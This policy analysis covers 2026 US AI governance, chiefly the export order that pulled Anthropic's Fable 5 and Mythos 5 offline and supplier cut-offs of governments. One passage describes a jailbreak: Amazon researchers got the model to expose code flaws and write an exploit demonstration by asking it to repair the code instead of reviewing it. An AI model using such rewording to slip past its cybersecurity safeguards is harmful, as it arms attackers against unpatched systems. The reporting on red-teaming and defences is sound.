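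The Senate Armed Services Committee describes these provisions as writing the Pentagon's existing review process into law. Only Congress could then change the process, whereas the defence secretary can change it while it remains a directive. A developer that has accepted all lawful uses would have a firmer basis for refusing to help with a prohibited weapon, but it would gain no right to inspect how the military used its model.

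Another part of the draft might make it harder for the Pentagon to drop a supplier quietly. The department would have to widen the choice of models on GenAI.mil and give Congress an annual plan listing those it intends to add or remove. If it changed that plan, it would have 30 days to notify the defence committees and explain why. Officials could still remove a developer's model after a quarrel.

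### What the draft leaves out on surveillance

The draft restricts AI surveillance of people in the United States but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The restriction covers monitoring, tracking and profiling, as well as unconstitutional analysis of information about people, "regardless of the origin of the data". Even so, the exemption seems to permit analyzing purchased data, a practice Amodei wanted to stop. Bloomberg Tax reported the clause as a ban on AI surveillance.

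The section also applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting. A model that sorts millions of purchased location records to find protesters is neither, so the ban would not cover it. Despite its qualifications, OpenAI's contract restricts this use more than the Senate's bill would.

The committee adopted much of a stricter bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced a few days earlier. That bill would have forbidden the Pentagon to monitor people in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause, though it had the same exemption for lawful activities, which weakened the rule. The committee removed the warrant requirement altogether and replaced "continuous and rigorous human oversight" in the policy statement with "appropriate human oversight".

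The committee's draft is stricter than Coons and Reed's bill on one point, because it does not let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. Their bill would have allowed the exemption if he found the weapon safer than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

Other members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons, which the committee's draft does not. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a bill in July that would make commanders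 check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. That rule would address a danger that an off-switch cannot, because an operator who trusts a mistaken target has no reason to stop the attack.

### The bill after the November elections

None of these limits was law by mid-November 2026. The Senate committee approved its draft of the authorization act 18-9, but on 14 July a motion to move towards debate failed in the full Senate, where the 50-46 vote fell short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version 216-212 on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig reported that staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, which Congress might take up before the end of the year.

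Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because the parties disagree about total defence spending and possible new military action against Iran. The AI provisions have had bipartisan support in the Senate committee, but they could fail along with the rest of the bill.

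If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the committees have to start again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee and could try to restore the warrant requirement that he and Coons first proposed. A new bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

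## The June 2026 export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The order affected Anthropic's commercial business, whereas the company's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude.

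### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

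The underlying model is exceptionally good at hacking. An earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April, could find unknown flaws in software and link several of them into a complete attack without human help. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both test ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. Anthropic at first thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months later.

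To make that release safe, Anthropic trained Fable to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers to catch hacking attempts. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Testers from Anthropic, the US and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic warned at launch that narrower ones would probably turn up. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, which came three days before the export order.

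### How Amazon's finding reached the White House

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards in the week of its launch. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

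National security officials had already begun to distrust Anthropic. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

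On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic refused and had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted by Rozenshtein. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier warning that officials considered Fable a national security threat. Both accounts can be true. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the models was the only way to meet the deadline. It spent the time disputing the evidence instead, and officials could fairly call that a refusal.

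### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. A model must find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the same knowledge against anyone who had not yet installed the repair. In one case Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could produce the demonstration. The company asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She argued that defenders need a model to repair code, explain why a repair matters and write tests for it, and that these tasks bypass no guardrail. Kahn notes that the technique, as Moussouris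 described it, did not unlock the model's ability to link flaws into whole attacks. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Sacks described the jailbreak much more gravely, as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials published no evidence for that description with the order, and the public information about Amazon's technique mostly supports Anthropic. But the government had a reason for caution even apart from these particular flaws. If a change of wording could get past the safeguards within days of the launch, attackers might soon find a better method, and by Anthropic's own account, the model behind those safeguards could attack software more effectively than any other.

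Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards can fail in narrow ways, and that recalling models for such failures would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The decision to recall Fable therefore depended on how likely someone was to find a much worse jailbreak before Anthropic did. The thousands of hours of failed attempts suggested that such a jailbreak would be hard to find, but could not rule it out.

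### How a licensing rule became a worldwide shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without the public consultation that a general rule requires, and the licence requirement takes effect immediately. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

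The letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the two models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Permanent residents are exempt. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to give the models to a French engineer working for it in San Francisco on a temporary visa, just as it would for a bank in Paris. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

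The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But the requirement applied immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If it had left the models running, any unlicensed foreign user could have exposed it to prosecution. By 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. The threat of penalties was enough to make Anthropic shut the models down itself, so the government did not need access to its servers.

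The extent of the shutdown depended partly on what Anthropic knew about its customers. A developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Business customers would still have been difficult, because they often connect a model to internal tools and automated agents. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that foreign employees may use the model through such a tool without logging in to the model directly, so the customer would also have had to control access.

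*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, because American customers who lost the model would have had a reason to complain to the government. Anthropic's technical explanation is convincing for the first night but less complete for the next two weeks, when the company might have been able to vet a few large American customers.

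### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

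Both provisions govern exports, and Anthropic probably exports nothing when a foreigner uses Fable, because the user never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. House members apparently thought existing law did not cover it. On this reading, the department could stop Anthropic from giving its foreign employees Fable's weights, but not from letting foreign customers use the model.

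The government has two main ways to argue that access to a model counts as an export. One concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the argument works, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule does not treat sharing object code as releasing the technology, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

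The other argument, which Rozenshtein raised, treats individual answers as exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, but most of Fable's answers would not. To justify barring all foreign users from all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was in dispute. The letter also named the two models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop.

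The letter's worldwide scope is another problem, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The government might answer that a ban limited to a hostile agency's own country would achieve little, since the agency could easily open an account through a third country.

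Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The government lifted the controls within three weeks.

### The reasons given and the review available

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but did not explain how they would do so or what they would use the models for. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only spoken evidence of a jailbreak and had worked out for itself which report probably led to the order.

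Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

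Anthropic later reported that researchers at the same centre had tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's specialists had a high opinion of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. But they may have formed this view only after the order, and even strong safeguards may be too weak for an unusually dangerous model.

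Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick about the order on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether it had tested rival models by the same standard, who could restore access, and what criteria that person would use.

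The letter would remain in force until another letter replaced it. Anthropic could apply for licences, persuade the department to withdraw the letter, or sue, and it chose to negotiate. Its lawsuits over the Pentagon's exclusion had by then lasted three months without a final ruling, and with its best product offline, it had little reason to wait that long.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The American legal technology company, which has employees in Canada, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving much less of the order to cancel.

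### The return of the two models

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick required licences for foreign users | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted a list of organisations | Off for everyone | Returning to approved US organisations |
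| 30 June | The department lifted both controls | Off until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopened Fable 5 | Public | Approved organisations, with more under discussion |

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

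The first concession covered only Mythos 5. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Anthropic described those on the list as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress", but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

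The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This sequence makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. It also gave defenders of power grids and banks a head start in fixing their software.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). He was describing something very like a required approval, although no law required Anthropic to get one before offering a model to Americans.

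In return, Anthropic agreed to monitor and address security risks, help write standards for later models and tell the government about any malicious use it found, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own, more detailed announcement, the company promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and supply computing power for government tests. If Anthropic broke a promise, Lutnick could punish it by sending another letter.

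Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time, and its older model Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests instead. That figure covers only one method Anthropic already knew about, so it is little guide to how Fable would withstand a new one. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's description partly supports her prediction.

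Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the attacker's gain, if weaker models can do the same, but higher on ease, because it took only a change of wording. A shared score might have given Anthropic and the administration a more definite basis for discussion on 12 June, though they would still have had to agree on what score should lead a government to pull a model.

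### Costs to users and allied governments' reactions

Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Businesses that had built it into their products faced interruptions and had to find every internal tool that sent requests to it. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. In an open letter, they wrote that it was dangerous to weaken defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly, and pointed to the growing abilities of Chinese models. Anthropic had recently filed to go public, and rivals were competing hard for its customers.

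Allied governments had been seeking access to Mythos since April to secure their own software. Axios said losing the model had "stunted" their cyber capabilities. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with Trump in the room, Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

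Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. When the government lifted the licence requirement, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when to restore access for international partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who got the model after giving up formal control.

### The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release.

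OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and thought it might have to release the model in stages. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, or the release to start with only about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the terms, calling them the best route to a broad release within weeks. But it said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI released the model broadly in July.

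Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the company had shared its limited-release plan with senior officials, according to reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, so OpenAI had good reason to think he might threaten it too if it refused. A request also benefited the government because it left no formal order for a court to strike down.

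The June order may have been another attempt to punish Anthropic. Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and officials reportedly did not plan to impose them on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the administration restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, so it was evidently worried about more than one company. It still treated the two differently, since OpenAI negotiated the terms of a launch and Anthropic had to withdraw models people were already using.

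### Review before release after June

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains. The agencies would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary review. Under that review, a developer could give officials access to its model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose trusted partners for early use.

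The executive order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The Commerce Department then imposed a licence requirement under a different law. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may decline the review, but it risks export controls if it does.

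The White House completed its framework in August but had not published it by early September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that large developers had read the framework while open-source developers had largely been left out. Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. That argument is weaker for the procedure and deadlines, which smaller developers need to know to plan a launch.

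On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the document has no legal force and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Sanger (2026) reported in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord also leaves unclear when the government may intervene, on what grounds and with which tools, according to Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

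By October the United States had a standing review process that was nominally voluntary, with rules the public had not seen. Congress had passed no AI law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would allow only a federal judge to suspend a model.

A 30-day review might not have prevented the June shutdown. Officials had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its launch, and Amazon found the jailbreak afterwards. A developer that completes the new review could face the same problem. The executive order's framework for early access does not establish how much evidence officials need to recall a model already in use, or how much time its developer should get to respond.

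## Suppliers that cut off foreign governments

Allied governments had no say in the June 2026 order that delayed their access to Mythos 5. The Pentagon can threaten to exclude or compel an American supplier. A foreign government has fewer ways to pressure the same company, which must also obey Washington. Many governments still run ministries and armed forces on technology that neither they nor their own companies control, and since 2022 suppliers have cut some of them off.

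### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A later Guardian report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, said the system collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) says the military reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate what it collected, and could compare the results with its AI targeting systems. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the recordings helped officers prepare airstrikes. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, said the purpose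 of the collection was to fight terrorism.

In May 2025, Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. It opened a new review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that its standard terms forbid the kind of use The Guardian had described.

Microsoft and the lawyers reviewed financial records, internal documents and staff messages, but did not open the stored files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft does not read customers' content in such investigations. The reviewers found evidence for parts of the report, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

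Microsoft ran the computers, so it could cut the unit off without anyone's help, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But Microsoft knew little more than Anthropic did about how its customer used the product. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources who had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. A host that inspected its customers' files would detect breaches of its terms sooner, but few governments would trust it with their secrets.

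Lawfare took Microsoft's decision as proof that companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches", in this case to limit a state's surveillance. But the decision had a narrow effect. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says the company still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services, including language translation, and continued to help Israel defend its networks. Another unit could presumably use the remaining services for the same kind of surveillance, and Microsoft might again learn of it from a newspaper. To reduce that risk, the company is tightening its checks before it signs national security contracts and has given employees an anonymous way to report misuse.

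Unit 8200 also had time to move its data before it lost access. Several sources told The Guardian that the unit had kept as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls in a Dutch data centre. It appears to have moved them out of the country within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft removed tools and storage the unit might have used later, but the unit probably kept the recordings. Microsoft could have suspended the services in early August, but that would have meant cutting off a military customer during a war over an allegation it had not checked.

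By May 2026, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, according to estimates reported by Globes. Microsoft was left mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

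Years before Microsoft restricted Israel's use of its products, Google and Amazon had reportedly promised Israel that they would never do the same. In 2021 they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud and AI services. According to leaked Israeli finance ministry documents cited in an investigation by +972 Magazine, the two companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if it breaches their terms of service. If they did, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

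These terms resemble the Pentagon's all-lawful-uses clause, but they also bar the supplier from cutting the customer off. Google replied that it had always been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern the contract. Amazon said it does not discuss its customers, and the finance ministry called the agreements confidential.

Israeli officials feared that a foreign court might order a cut-off, or that employees and shareholders might pressure the companies into one. The contract is a good defence against staff and investors, because managers can point to the penalties, but a weaker one against a court or a government. According to the documents, Israel's demands about how the companies should respond to American orders "might collide" with US law, and the companies would then have to break one or the other.

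That concession was about orders to hand over data. If a court forbids the companies to tell Israel about such an order, they must reportedly alert it with a coded payment, such as 1,000 shekels when the order is American. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. An American order to stop serving Israel would also put the contract in conflict with the law, and a company that honored the contract would risk punishment in the United States.

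### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink provides satellite internet, not AI, but its supplier's control over it affected a war. Elon Musk's SpaceX runs the network and sent terminals to Ukraine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Musk called it the country's "communication backbone", especially at the front, where the fighting had destroyed almost every other internet connection.

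In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, a port in Russian-occupied Crimea, so that it could attack Russian warships with drones. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to DW's *Ukraine* (2023). Mykhailo Podolyak, an aide to President Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that the surviving ships later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities and killed civilians. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk at first claimed that Musk had switched off existing coverage. Fortune (2023) reported Isaacson's correction that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed Starlink already worked as far as Crimea.

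Reuters described a more serious incident in a July 2025 investigation, which Daily Asian Age reprinted as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the matter said that on or around 30 September 2022, Musk ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later recaptured the town.

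SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted, although its sources believed he feared nuclear retaliation by Russia. People near the front described the blackout independently of the sources inside the company, so the outage is better established than Musk's part in it. If he ordered it, he took away a service that soldiers were using in battle, which is harder to defend than declining to extend one. Some senior US officials also feared escalation, but they answered to an elected president.

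SpaceX had no military contract and was supplying terminals for free when Musk turned down the Crimea request, according to *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (Copp, 2023). The Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine in June 2023 under a $23 million contract. That September, US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said the military needed assurances that commercial services would be available in wartime, and that without them such services were only a convenience in peacetime.

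In December 2024 the Pentagon bought Ukraine more access to Starshield, an encrypted military version of Starlink. The deal raised the number of terminals using Starshield from 500 to 3,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024). In March 2026 Musk wrote that the US government operates Starshield and that it is "not under SpaceX control", EurAsian Times reported.

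If he is right, the contracts moved control of the off-switch for those terminals from Musk to Washington, not to Ukraine. The contracts also cover only a small share of the more than 50,000 terminals Ukraine had received by April 2025. For the ordinary network, Ukraine has Musk's public promise of March 2025 that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals", quoted by Zadorozhnyy in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

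The United States also depends on SpaceX, and has about $22 billion in contracts with it. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt they had to examine whether it counted as notice that he was ending the contract.

### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

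In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court's judges had issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, as heise online's *Criminal Court* explained. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) warned that month that Microsoft, a key technology partner of the court, risked severe civil and criminal penalties.

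*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, May 2025) cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled prosecutor Karim Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft has never clearly explained who disabled the account. A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Smith said in June 2025 that Microsoft had never stopped serving the court as a whole, which could be true even if it had cut off one official. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the decision was the court's, "not Microsoft's" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When one MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward replied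 "We did" and added that the court can switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

Whoever disabled the account was almost certainly responding to the sanctions. As with Anthropic's models in June 2026, the threat of penalties was enough.

Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly found a way to avoid a repeat. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, they concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which employees may use it. That argument might protect an institution with one sanctioned official, but it would help little if Washington sanctioned the whole institution, because Microsoft's customer would then be the sanctioned party.

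The Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions against the International Criminal Court (ICC). By the end of October 2025, the ICC had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, according to University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025). Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* describes openDesk as an open-source alternative, meaning anyone may run and modify it.

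### What determines the damage

On 5 February 2026, SpaceX used its control of Starlink against Russia by cutting off terminals that were not registered in Ukraine, including some that Russian units were using. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reported that Russian forces had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days. Most Ukrainian users had registered in time and kept their service. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that by 9 February Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own terminals to the front.

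| Customer | Who could stop the service | Reason for the cut-off | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian troops near Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX | Musk's order, according to Reuters' sources | None that worked as well at the front |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Microsoft or the court | US sanctions | A Swiss email account |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Breach of Microsoft's terms | Another cloud, apparently arranged before the cut-off |
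| Russian forces, 2026 | SpaceX | Unregistered terminals | Russian terminals, within days |

In each case the service ran on a company's equipment, so the company could stop it without the customer's consent. Suppliers were freer to decide in some cases than in others. Microsoft chose to act against Unit 8200 when it could have just issued a warning, but it risked prosecution if it kept serving Khan.

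The harm depended mostly on how quickly the customer could find a substitute. An official can open a new mailbox in minutes, but an army cannot replace a satellite network in the middle of an attack. A government that relies on an AI model may find switching easy or hard. A simple agent can switch to a rival model almost at once, but the Pentagon's move off Claude took more than six months. A foreign ministry that lost a model overnight, as Fable 5's customers did, would have to work without one while it tested a replacement.

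### How governments are trying to protect themselves

The Khan case prompted calls in Europe for "digital sovereignty", the ability to run essential systems without depending on foreign companies. Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, said Germany had to do more to achieve it. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called for an independent European cloud. The British government seemed less alarmed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), it answered a parliamentary question in July 2025 about foreign suppliers withdrawing software by saying that Microsoft had strongly denied blocking Khan's account.

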